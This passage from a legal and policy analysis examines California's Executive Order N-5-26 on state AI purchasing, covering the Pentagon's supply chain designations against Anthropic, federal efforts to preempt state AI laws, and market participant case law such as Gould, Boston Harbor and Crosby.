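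The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" explains how one designation could fall while the other survived, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the older statute. But that difference does not explain why the two courts disagreed about the First Amendment. They may have disagreed partly because Judge Lin was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements, which were openly punitive, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal procurement decision.

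Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described narrower threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling created uncertainty for other contractors. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear this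 one. The case was still pending in November. In the California case, the March injunction was appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026).

The September ruling makes Newsom's charge of "missteps" harder to defend. One designation was unlawful, but an appeals court approved the other, which remains in force.

### How section 2 would work

Section 2 did not help Anthropic when Newsom signed it, because it covers only "new" federal designations and Hegseth had made his almost four weeks earlier. His refusal in June to reconsider probably does not count as new either, since it only left the existing designation in place. A designation by another federal agency would be new, as would another one from the Pentagon if it lost in court and tried again. The limit matters less than it seems, because California did not need section 2 to do business with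 Anthropic and later made its own contract with the company.

The State CISO must decide whether a new designation is "improper", but Newsom did not define the term. If it means unlawful, the State CISO would have to predict how federal courts will rule. In Anthropic's case, two courts split over designations that the same official signed on the same day. "Improper" could also mean that the evidence is too weak or that the government acted out of spite. Judge Lin found both, but a State CISO who applied either test to the surviving designation would disagree with the D.C. Circuit.

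A more useful test would be whether the federal concern is relevant to the state's purchase. Suppose Tamarack builds its benefits chatbot on a model from a developer that the Pentagon has just designated. If the Pentagon fears that the model will refuse to help with a weapons system, that has little to do with whether it can explain food assistance to a Fresno resident. But if the Pentagon fears that the developer is secretly copying data to a foreign government, California has as much reason to worry.

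The State CISO may not be able to tell whether a designation is political or based on a real security threat. In Anthropic's case, the government put its entire record on the public docket, so anyone could see how thin it was. But section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses, and a designation based on intelligence about foreign espionage would probably come with little explanation. A state official who dismissed such a designation as political could leave residents' records exposed. Newsom did not require the State CISO to consult federal officials, hear from the company or publish reasons.

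If the State CISO finds a designation improper and DGS and CDT issue guidance saying so, Tamarack would still have to compete for the contract, and the department would still have to assess the chatbot's risks. The guidance would help by reassuring a cautious purchasing officer who might otherwise see the federal label and choose another bidder. According to the press release, the larger aim is to let the state, "if needed", separate its procurement authorization process from the federal government's.

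### Whether a federal designation can restrict a state

Neither statute restricts what a state buys. Section 3252 applies to Pentagon purchases for national security systems, and Judge Lin noted that it does not let the secretary exclude a company from other federal agencies. Section 4713 covers more agencies, but all of them are federal. A broader exclusion order under the 2018 act would still concern federal procurement, and the government had not issued one against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley reviewed the litigation in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (Wiley Connect). California can therefore buy from a designated company without violating either statute, and section 2 does not put state law in conflict with federal law.

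Read literally, Hegseth's February declaration would have barred a state university with a Pentagon research contract from paying for Claude anywhere on campus, because such a university is a "partner that does business with the United States military". Judge Lin's August ruling removed that threat, but the university must still follow its contract's terms about which AI it can use for that research.

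Federal grants give Washington more leverage. Federal money helps pay for much of what California buys, including many of the systems behind Medicaid and food assistance, and federal agencies must approve some of those systems before helping to fund them. Grant rules already generally prohibit a state from using a federal grant to hire a company that the federal government has debarred (formally banned from its contracts). In a 2018 defense law, Congress also barred recipients from spending grant money on certain telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

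A supply chain risk designation under section 3252 or 4713 is not a debarment, so these rules do not automatically apply to a company like Anthropic. Congress could extend them or authorize an agency to do so. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the program's purpose, and it does not allow Congress to use them to coerce the states. A rule against spending Medicaid money on a designated company's AI might meet those requirements, but cutting off all of California's Medicaid money because its parks department uses Claude almost certainly would not.

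If the grant carried a valid condition, the State CISO's opinion would not affect the grant. If the condition covered the model in Tamarack's chatbot, the department would have to switch models, pay for the chatbot entirely from state funds, or risk losing the federal share. Section 2 guidance could help with the second option but could not waive the condition.

### Selling to both governments

Most large vendors want federal and state customers, so they have to consider both Newsom's certifications and Trump's requirements for "unbiased" AI. The White House budget office set out Trump's requirements in memo M-26-04, which implements Executive Order 14319 and applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The order's two principles are that a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that it must be ideologically neutral. The neutrality principle bars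 developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

Under M-26-04, agencies ask vendors for items such as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor could use much of the same material to explain its safeguards to California.

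Many of the safeguards are compatible too. If Tamarack finds that its chatbot gives more wrong answers in Spanish than in English, fixing the errors makes the model less biased in California's sense and more truthful in the federal sense. Trump's order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, so a model that rated identical job applications differently because of the applicant's name would be a problem for both customers.

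The clash begins when a vendor reduces bias by changing what the model says about a contested subject. Suppose Tamarack instructs its model to mention historical discrimination whenever someone asks why incomes differ between racial groups. A California official might accept that instruction as a safeguard against harmful bias, while a federal official might call it an ideological judgment that the user did not request. Newsom did not ask for such an instruction. DGS could avoid the conflict by defining harmful bias as unlawful discrimination or unequal accuracy. Defining it by how a model portrays different groups would make a conflict much more likely.

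Tamarack could sell two versions, as Anthropic did when it gave the military separate models and usage terms. That would solve the problem if the certification covered only the product California is buying. If it covered the company's policies as a whole, Tamarack would still have to explain truthfully why one customer gets a safeguard that another does not.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term raises a more serious version of the same difficulty. A company that accepts it can probably still attest to California that it guards against unlawful surveillance, because Newsom's examples also use the word "unlawful". Anthropic's two limits also ruled out uses that might be legal. As written, section 1 would not require other vendors to adopt those limits, even though the dispute over them apparently prompted the order. If DGS drafted a certification requiring them for every customer, a vendor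 that agreed would be taking Anthropic's position with the Pentagon and could receive the same designation under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

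## The White House framework and its exemption for state purchasing

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic for an "any lawful use" term, other federal agencies were starting the work Trump had assigned them in Executive Order 14365, his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Most of that work fell behind schedule, but the White House did publish the National Framework. This document matters most to a state that wants to use its purchasing to influence AI companies, because it proposes an exemption for state purchasing.

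### What the agencies have done

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before Trump's deadline, in a Department of Justice memorandum to employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, gives the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy of "global AI dominance" under light national rules. The task force still has to show a judge that a state law is unlawful, because inconsistency with a policy is not a legal claim.

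Trump's order does not require the task force to wait for the Commerce Department to refer a state law to it. Baker Botts told clients to expect a slow sequence of referral, Justice Department lawsuit and court injunction. The last two steps are unavoidable, but the Justice Department did not wait for a referral before joining xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in April, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. xAI is Elon Musk's company. The federal claim rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction.

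By early December 2026 the federal government does not appear to have sued California over an AI law, though the state looks like the obvious next defendant. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The closest case is a private suit that xAI filed in late 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to disclose a high-level summary of their training data. A federal district court refused to block the law while the case continues, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

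Much of the rest of Trump's order depends on a list of "onerous" state laws that the Commerce Department had to publish by 11 March. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the secretary of commerce decides which laws fit the first description. The department missed the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and does not appear to have published the list since.

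Without the list, two of the order's other tools can have little effect. Commerce was also supposed to issue a notice by 11 March making states with listed laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks. It had not done so by 24 April, and even if it issued the notice now, no state would have a listed law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days from the list's publication to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models, so that period has apparently not begun.

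Trump's instruction on other grants does not depend on the list. He told every agency to consider whether it could limit discretionary grants to states that do not enact a conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. He set no deadline, and Axios mentioned no such condition when it reported on the order's progress in April. An agency could still add one to its next round of grants.

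In July, almost four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect a chatbot to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly adjusts the answers for ideological ends may be deceiving them. If a state law forces the company to make those adjustments, the FTC reasons, the state law conflicts with the federal ban and is "impliedly preempted". The FTC's example was Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed, according to Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

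This theory has a gap because a company that told its users about an adjustment could presumably obey both the state law and the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at companies that distort outputs toward "undisclosed" objectives. A policy statement also explains only how an agency interprets a statute, so a court would have to find the conflict in the FTC Act itself. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

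White House staff have also called legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, a method that is not in the order. Axios described the calls as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for federal policy. They can stop a bill before any judge has to rule on it, but they are unlikely to persuade the Democrats who control California's legislature.

### The argument over fifty sets of rules

The administration's most practical argument is that complying with different state laws is expensive. If Tamarack sells its chatbot to banks in thirty states and each state requires its own risk assessment, Tamarack needs thirty assessments. Google can spread that expense over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up can't. That is why Trump's order singles out start-ups as the companies that a patchwork of state laws hurts most.

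Another argument for preemption is that the strictest large state can end up determining how models are designed for everyone, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. Trump complained that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders, and the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Trump also accused states of forcing ideology into models and warned that cumbersome rules could make the United States lose its race with foreign adversaries.

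States have mostly responded by passing laws. Six months after Trump's order, they were increasingly passing the kind he had warned against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Their best argument is that the federal government has offered little to replace those laws. The White House recommends some federal duties, such as chatbot features that reduce the risk of self-harm among minors. But it opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules, and it recommends nothing on discrimination by AI systems. If Congress followed the Framework, a state could lose a law like Colorado's original one without getting a federal AI rule on discrimination in return, although general civil rights laws would still apply.

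Defenders of state laws also argue that disclosure rules have benefits. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's July brief to the Ninth Circuit, which argues that large technology companies control the information about how their systems work and that laws like AB 2013 help people make informed decisions about those systems.

The case for uniform rules is strongest for training models, because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. It is weaker for the use of AI. For example, a landlord in Ohio who screens tenants with software already follows Ohio's housing law and doesn't need to know California's. The case is weakest for purchasing, because vendors already meet different bidding rules in every state. The federal government also sets its own conditions on the AI it buys, including the "unbiased AI" terms, so the White House would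 have had trouble explaining why states should not do the same.

### What the White House asked Congress to preempt

In Part VII, the last part of the Framework, the White House asks Congress to preempt "state AI laws that impose undue burdens" but does not define an undue burden. It also proposes three more specific limits. States should not regulate AI development at all, should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, and should not penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

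The White House also lists three powers that Congress should leave to the states. The first is enforcing general laws against AI developers and users, including laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. The second is zoning, so that states and cities can still decide where data centers go. The third is setting requirements "governing a state's own use of AI, whether through procurement or services" that the state provides, such as policing and public education.

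This purchasing exemption differs from the one in section 8(b) of Trump's December order, which covered "otherwise lawful" state laws relating to "State government procurement and use of AI". The order lists procurement and use separately, so a law about what a state buys would qualify even if it had little to do with how the state uses the product. In the Framework, procurement is one of the ways a state uses AI, so a purchasing rule seems to qualify only if it governs the state's use of AI.

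The change may be accidental, since the Framework is a four-page list of policy aims and lacks a statute's precision. If it was deliberate, California could do nothing about it, because Trump's order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The difference would matter if Congress copied either wording into law.

That depends on a Congress with different priorities. Democrats won large majorities in the House and Senate in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to be at the top of the agenda when the new members arrive in January. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children. From then on, the White House will need Democratic votes for any preemption law, and Democrats have little reason to narrow the purchasing exemption a Republican president proposed.

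### How much of Newsom's order fits the exemption

Most of N-5-26 relies on the state's power over its own purchasing, which the White House had already recommended that states keep. Newsom's press release nevertheless presented the order as a response to Trump. The table compares each part of the order with the Framework's wording, which is the narrower of the two.

| Part of N-5-26 | Subject | "A state's own use of AI"? |
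|---|---|---|
| Section 1, applied to the product on offer | Safeguards in AI that California is buying | Yes |
| Section 1, applied to the whole company | A vendor's policies toward all its customers | Doubtful |
| Section 2 | Buying from a company with a federal supply chain designation | Yes |
| Section 3 | Excluding vendors because of court findings on privacy or civil liberties | Doubtful |
| Section 4 | State employees' use of generative AI | Yes |
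| Section 5 | Watermarks on state departments' images and video | Yes |

"Defiance" is therefore a poor description of most of the order. Training state employees to use chatbots and asking bidders how they tested the chatbots they want to sell do not contradict the Framework. Section 2 comes closer to defiance because it invites a state official to reject a federal finding about a supplier. But California would then be disagreeing with the Pentagon or another agency about a particular company, and the White House proposed letting states make their own purchasing decisions.

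The exemption is also politically useful to California. If federal officials attacked the certifications as another burdensome state AI law, the state could quote the White House's own recommendation in response, though a judge would not have to give it any weight.

### Lawsuits and grant conditions

Section 8(b) limits only the recommendation to Congress, so the AI Litigation Task Force could sue over a state's purchasing rules without violating Trump's order.

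The task force would have little to challenge in N-5-26 itself, but a finished certification on harmful bias would be easier to challenge. The Justice Department could then adapt its argument from Colorado and claim that California was pressing vendors to adjust their models' answers according to race or sex. The purchasing exemption would not block an equal protection claim, because the Constitution binds a state when it buys as well as when it regulates, and Congress cannot exempt a state from that guarantee. DGS could weaken this claim too by defining harmful bias as unlawful discrimination.

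The FTC's theory would be harder to apply to a state purchase. If California asks Tamarack how it adjusts its benefits chatbot to reduce bias, and Tamarack explains, Tamarack has not deceived its customer. The FTC might respond that the residents who use the chatbot are the ones who need to know. California could address that objection by posting the explanation on the chatbot's website.

Grant conditions are a more serious threat, because a state that needs the money may give in without a lawsuit. The weakness of California's order may help the state here. Trump told agencies to consider conditions on states "enacting an AI law", and a governor's request for recommendations is hard to call an enacted law, while a question in DGS's bidding documents is only slightly easier to call one. SB 892, the purchasing bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would clearly have counted as an enacted AI law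 if he had signed it.

An agency could ignore that distinction and offer a California department a research grant on the condition that the state drop its certification while the grant lasts. California would then have to refuse the money, accept bids without the certification, or argue in court that the agency had no authority to impose the condition. A small grant would be easy to refuse. If many agencies imposed the same condition, the state might decide that the certification was not worth the lost funding.

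### A vendor's other customers

The words "own use" create the most difficulty for section 1. Suppose Tamarack also sells software that private security firms in Texas use to identify people on camera. California does not buy that software, but a certification on unlawful surveillance could require Tamarack to describe what it does to stop those firms from misusing it. The firms' use of the software is not California's own use on any ordinary reading.

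California would reply that a buyer may ask about a supplier's general conduct before trusting it with residents' records. That is reasonable, and a private bank might ask the same question. The reply works well under the December wording, because the question relates to a procurement. Under the Framework's wording, California would need to connect the camera software to the benefits chatbot. That would be easy if both products ran on the same model or the same staff handled the data from both, but harder if they shared only a company name.

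Section 3 has a similar problem, since a court's finding might concern a product that California never bought. But section 3 is not limited to AI. A rule that excluded vendors of any kind after certain court judgments might escape preemption simply because it would not be an "AI law."

The White House's objection to penalizing developers for other people's crimes could also apply to the certifications. Newsom wants vendors to explain how they prevent the "exploitation or distribution of illegal content", but users are often the ones who make or distribute it. Asking about a company's safeguards does not penalize it for what users did, but rejecting its bid because users had evaded those safeguards would come much closer to doing so, especially if the company had taken every precaution its competitors had.

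### When a purchase reaches into development

The White House wants to bar states from regulating AI development, but it did not explain how that ban fits with the exemption for state purchasing. Purchasing conditions can easily affect development. California already asks vendors, through its model contract terms, to measure bias in their training data, and choosing training data is part of developing a model. If Tamarack had to replace some of its data to win the benefits contract, the state would influence development through a purchase for its own use.

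The two provisions would be compatible if "regulate" covered only rules that a company must follow whether or not it sells to the state. California could then ask any question about development as long as it asked as a customer. A company opposing the certification would argue that the ban has no stated exceptions, and that a state with California's budget can change how developers train their models without passing a law. Courts have faced the same argument over other purchasing rules, and bills in Congress differ in how they word the exemption.

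Limiting every question to the product California is buying would avoid most of these disputes. But a certification that narrow would give Tamarack no reason to change how it treats its other customers, so it would do little to shape the market as Newsom wanted.

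## Court rulings on when a state buyer becomes a regulator

If a company sued over a finished certification, California would probably argue that federal preemption does not apply to procurement. It would reason that a state setting terms for its own contracts is acting as a buyer, that buyers may choose their terms, and that federal laws overriding state regulation do not restrict those choices. Judges have accepted each of these premises in some cases and rejected it in others, mostly in disputes over labor, trucking and air pollution. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so these cases are mainly useful for predicting what would happen if it did.

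### Two protections that share a name

The market participant doctrine began as a defense to claims under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed South Dakota to sell cement from its state-owned plant only to in-state customers during a shortage, partly because a private manufacturer may choose its customers.

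The defense has limits even in Commerce Clause cases. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold state-owned timber on the condition that buyers process it in Alaska. Four justices concluded that Alaska was participating in the timber market but regulating the separate market for processing. By the same reasoning, California could more easily defend terms for the chatbot it buys than terms for software the vendor sells to someone else.

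A company could challenge California's certifications under the dormant Commerce Clause without waiting for Congress to act. But the claim would be as weak as it is against the best-known state AI laws, because section 1, like those laws, does not favor local vendors.

Preemption poses a different problem because Congress has acted. The Ninth Circuit's *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Maintenance District* (2007) describes the doctrine in preemption cases as "a presumption about congressional intent". Judges presume that when Congress overrides state regulation, it does not mean to stop states from buying and selling as a private business would. Since this is only a presumption, its strength can vary between federal statutes, and Congress can remove it.

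### When a purchase amounts to regulation

Wisconsin made the simplest version of California's argument and lost. State officials kept a list of companies with court-confirmed violations of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions and collective bargaining, in three separate cases within five years. Purchasing agents could not buy anything from a listed company for three years.

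Wisconsin put Gould Inc. on the list in 1982 for violations by several of its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's law in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. Justice Harry Blackmun called this "a distinction without a difference", because the state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations. Congress had put the National Labor Relations Board in charge of remedies for those violations, and Wisconsin had added its own punishment. At least four other states had similar laws, and Blackmun thought each one weakened the board's control a little more.

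A private company could have boycotted Gould for the same reason, but Blackmun wrote that government "occupies a unique position of power in our society" and must accept limits that private buyers do not.

Seven years later, the Court upheld a purchasing condition that also involved labor relations. A judge had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up Boston Harbor and had made no allowance for delays caused by labor disputes. Officials expected the job to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions. The unions promised not to strike for ten years, and in return every worker on the project had to join a union within seven days. The agency then required all its contractors to accept the agreement. An association of nonunion builders sued.

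The U.S. Supreme Court was again unanimous in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. Blackmun wrote that the NLRA preempts state regulation, but that the agency was buying construction much as a private developer would. It wanted the work done quickly and cheaply, and it had tailored the condition to "one particular job". Nonunion builders could accept the terms for this project or look for work elsewhere.

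Blackmun also noted that a private company can try to "regulate" its suppliers by boycotting them over labor policy. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a company doing this is not acting as a typical buyer. California therefore could not prove that it was acting as a typical buyer merely by finding a few private companies that make the same demand.

California lost a case of this kind in 2008 over AB 1889, a law that barred employers from using state grants and certain other state funds to support or oppose union organizing. Employers had to certify that they had not done so and keep records to prove it. Any taxpayer could sue a suspected violator, which might owe the state three times what it had misspent.

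In *Chamber of Commerce of United States v. Brown* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act preempted two provisions of a California law, because Congress wanted employers to be free to argue about unions as long as they did not threaten or bribe anyone. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that it was "beyond dispute" that California had acted as a regulator. He relied on the law's preamble, which stated a policy on labor relations rather than a purchasing need.

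California replied that employers could still say whatever they liked with their own money. Stevens answered that the cost of separating the funds and the risk of lawsuits would pressure employers to keep quiet or refuse state money.

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer called the choice between regulator and market participant a "false dichotomy", according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap*. He thought a state could decide what its money pays for without regulating a market or taking part in it. That view would help California defend its AI procurement order, but most of the Court did not share it.

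### Which terms a buyer may choose

Lower courts needed a way to tell cases like *Gould* from cases like *Boston Harbor*. The test the Ninth Circuit uses comes from a dispute over tow trucks in Bedford, Texas. The city had rotated police towing jobs among local companies, but in 1995 decided to give them all to one contractor. The winner had to arrive within 15 minutes and have access to a truck that could tow a tractor-trailer. A losing bidder argued that a federal trucking law expressly preempted the city's terms.

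The judges rejected that argument in the Fifth Circuit's *Cardinal Towing & Auto Repair, Inc. v. City of Bedford* (1999), and they drew two questions from the Supreme Court's rulings:

- Does the condition essentially serve the government's own interest in efficiently buying what it needs, judging by how private parties typically behave in similar circumstances?
- Is the condition narrow enough to rule out the inference that its main goal was to promote a general policy rather than solve a particular purchasing problem?

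Bedford satisfied both parts of the test. Its contract terms dealt with speed, equipment, insurance and record keeping, which a private customer would care about. The city also considered only how bidders would serve the city, so a company that took an hour to reach its other customers could still have won the contract.

The Ninth Circuit has read the test generously. In *Engine Manufacturers*, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area required operators of street sweepers, buses, garbage trucks and other fleets to choose cleaner vehicles. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, though California can do so if it first obtains a federal waiver. Manufacturers argued that the rules had nothing to do with efficient buying because they were meant to reduce pollution.

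Judge William Fletcher answered that "efficient" does not merely mean "cheap". A state may buy products that serve its policy goals, just as private companies consider more than price. The evidence showed that FedEx and UPS had chosen to add less-polluting vehicles to their own fleets.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the rules only for purchases by state and local governments and sent the rest of the case back to the trial court. The Supreme Court had already ruled in the same litigation that a vehicle standard can be preempted even if it applies to purchasers rather than manufacturers. California therefore could not defend a rule requiring private hospitals to buy only certified AI by calling it procurement.

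The Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Rancho Santiago Community College District* (2010) made the test even easier for states to pass. The college district had approved a union agreement for construction projects that cost more than $200,000 and drew on a $337 million bond measure. Its board had heard estimates that the agreement could raise costs by 0% to 30%. The court upheld the agreement and held that a state needs to satisfy only one of the two *Cardinal Towing* questions. It also declined to consider whether the district had made a good bargain, reasoning that Congress had no reason to preempt only bad bargains.

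But the judges took from *Gould* the limit that a state is not pursuing efficient procurement when it tries to affect private conduct "unrelated to the performance of contractual obligations to the state". This limit explains the following rulings better than the number of contracts each condition covered. The Fifth Circuit, the Ninth Circuit and OnLabor discuss these rulings.

| Purchasing condition | Court and year | What it controlled | Result |
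|---|---|---|---|
| No federal contracts for companies that permanently replace strikers | D.C. Circuit, 1996 | Contractors' conduct on all their projects | Preempted |
| San Francisco's rule that contractors offer benefits to domestic partners | Federal trial court in California, 1998 | Benefits for contractors' entire workforces | Preempted |
| A union agreement for a Southern California water project | Ninth Circuit, 1998 | Work on that project | Upheld |
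| A federal rule that agencies neither require nor forbid union agreements | D.C. Circuit, 2002 | Work on projects with federal funding | Upheld |
| Michigan's ban on governments signing union agreements for construction | Sixth Circuit, 2013 | Work on public projects | Upheld |

Michigan's ban applied across the state and had no end date, so OnLabor considered the decision a significant expansion of the doctrine. But the ban did not affect how builders treated their workers on private projects. The two conditions that failed, by contrast, covered contractors' other business. This suggests that DGS could require a certification for every AI contract California signs and still be acting as a purchaser, as long as each vendor's answers concern its work for the state.

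### When federal law overrides the choice

A purchasing rule can also fail because it interferes with a policy that Congress has assigned to someone else. In June 1996, Massachusetts generally barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, to protest the military government's human rights abuses. Where those companies could still compete, their bids carried a 10% penalty, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)* (2006). Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma.

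In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law, although Congress had not mentioned state purchasing. Congress had aimed its own sanctions mainly at new investment, let the president ease or tighten them, and asked him to develop a strategy with other countries. Massachusetts had a fixed rule that covered far more business, and the president could not lift it in exchange for reforms. FPRI's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) describes the ruling as resting on "narrow legal grounds", because it depended on how the two sets of sanctions overlapped.

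Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* even though its law shared Congress's ultimate aim. In its brief, *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the Justice Department acknowledged the shared aim but objected that the state law punished companies whose only link to Burma was through a parent, subsidiary or affiliate. California could repeat this mistake with its certification on surveillance. If it turned Tamarack away because a sister company sold cameras to a foreign police force, and Congress had chosen milder sanctions against that country, *Crosby* would be a serious obstacle.

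Express preemption can reach contract terms too. The Port of Los Angeles made trucking companies sign an agreement before they could carry cargo there. The Ninth Circuit's *American Trucking Associations v. Los Angeles* (2011) upheld most of the agreement but struck down a term on the use of employee drivers, holding that the market participant doctrine did not cover it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (2013) then struck down two more terms, including one on off-street parking. The federal trucking law preempts only provisions with "the force and effect of law", and the justices found that the port's terms had that force because criminal penalties could enforce them.

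That reasoning weakens the part of *Engine Manufacturers* where Fletcher said that fines and criminal sanctions would not turn a purchasing rule into regulation. California would be safer relying on the remedies any customer has, such as ending the contract or claiming damages for breach.

### Excluding vendors over court findings

Section 3 of N-5-26 seeks reforms to exclude vendors over court findings on privacy and civil liberties. It closely resembles the Wisconsin law, which also relied on court findings and excluded companies whose violations had no connection to what the state was buying.

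Under a three-year ban, a discrimination judgment over Tamarack's chatbot for banks would automatically bar the company from supplying the separate benefits chatbot. A judge would probably call that a punishment, and California would have trouble defending it as an ordinary purchasing decision.

Wisconsin lost because Congress had made the labor board responsible for the remedies, not simply because the state had punished a company. No federal agency has comparable control over AI, and Congress has not placed privacy and civil liberties as a whole under one regulator. A state may use its contracts to regulate where federal law leaves it room. If a judge decided that section 3 was regulation, California would lose the market participant defense, but the challenger would still have to identify a federal law that displaced the rule.

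The risk therefore depends on which violations GovOps includes. Violations of California's own privacy and civil rights laws would be the safest, because the state would be adding a consequence to its own rules. GovOps would need to check federal statutes one by one, since Congress may have meant the remedies in some of them to be exclusive. Labor violations should stay off the list. A judgment that a company had spied on union organizers might look like a civil liberties violation, but excluding the company for breaking the NLRA would repeat what the Court struck down in *Gould*.

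Congress could change this analysis by creating a federal AI regulator with its own penalties. A California ban on companies that had violated the federal AI law would then look much like the ban that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down. Blackmun left some room for state spending policies on matters of only "peripheral concern" to a federal scheme, but repeat violations of the scheme would not be peripheral.

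GovOps could also make the rule look more like purchasing. Blackmun criticized the "rigid and undiscriminating" way Wisconsin's law worked, since three violations led to a ban whatever the circumstances. California could instead have each department consider what the company did, whether it has fixed the problem and whether the violation bears on the contract. For example, a state hospital has the same reason as a private one to hesitate before giving patient records to a company that a court found had sold such records.

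Case-by-case decisions would also help California defend against due process and equal protection claims. The company in *Gould* raised both against Wisconsin, along with its argument that the NLRA preempted the law, but the courts never reached them. A vendor that had a chance to respond before California excluded it would have weaker grounds for such claims.

### Certifying a product or a whole company

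Section 1 is easiest to defend if the certification covers only the product on offer. A department that asks Tamarack how often its benefits chatbot gives wrong answers in Spanish is asking the kind of question Bedford asked about response times. A private insurer buying a similar chatbot would want to know too. Under *Engine Manufacturers*, California's concern for equality would not matter, because the state may have policy goals for its own purchases.

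Questions about the whole company are harder to defend. How security firms in Texas use Tamarack's camera software has nothing to do with how well its chatbot answers questions about food assistance. If California rejected Tamarack for failing to control those firms, the condition would resemble San Francisco's rule on domestic partners, which covered employees who never worked on a city contract.

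California could try to prove that private buyers ask similar questions, as the defenders of the fleet rules did with FedEx and UPS. Many large companies have codes of conduct that apply to a supplier's entire business. That evidence would help, but a challenger would answer with Blackmun's remark in *Boston Harbor* that a company boycotting suppliers over policy is not acting as a typical buyer. California would do better to connect each question to the purchase, which the National Framework's purchasing exemption would also require.

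What the state does with the answers also matters. If Tamarack could admit to having no safeguards for the camera software without hurting its bid, California would have put little pressure on Tamarack's other business. The pressure would grow if departments scored the explanations or set a minimum standard.

Even a certification without a minimum standard can have regulatory effects, as *Brown* shows. Stevens gave weight to the cost of keeping records, the lack of a clear safe harbor and the threat of triple damages. A false certification about AI could expose a vendor to similar risks, because the California False Claims Act also allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the state's behalf. The risk is greater when the question is vague. Tamarack can say with confidence whether it tested its chatbot in Spanish last month, but it would struggle to certify that its products protect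 "human autonomy". A cautious company might give up a lawful line of business rather than defend such a statement in court.

The aim to "shape market behavior" in N-5-26's preamble would make California's case harder. A challenger would quote those words alongside *Brown*, in which Justice Stevens used the preamble to a California statute to show that the state was not acting as an ordinary buyer.

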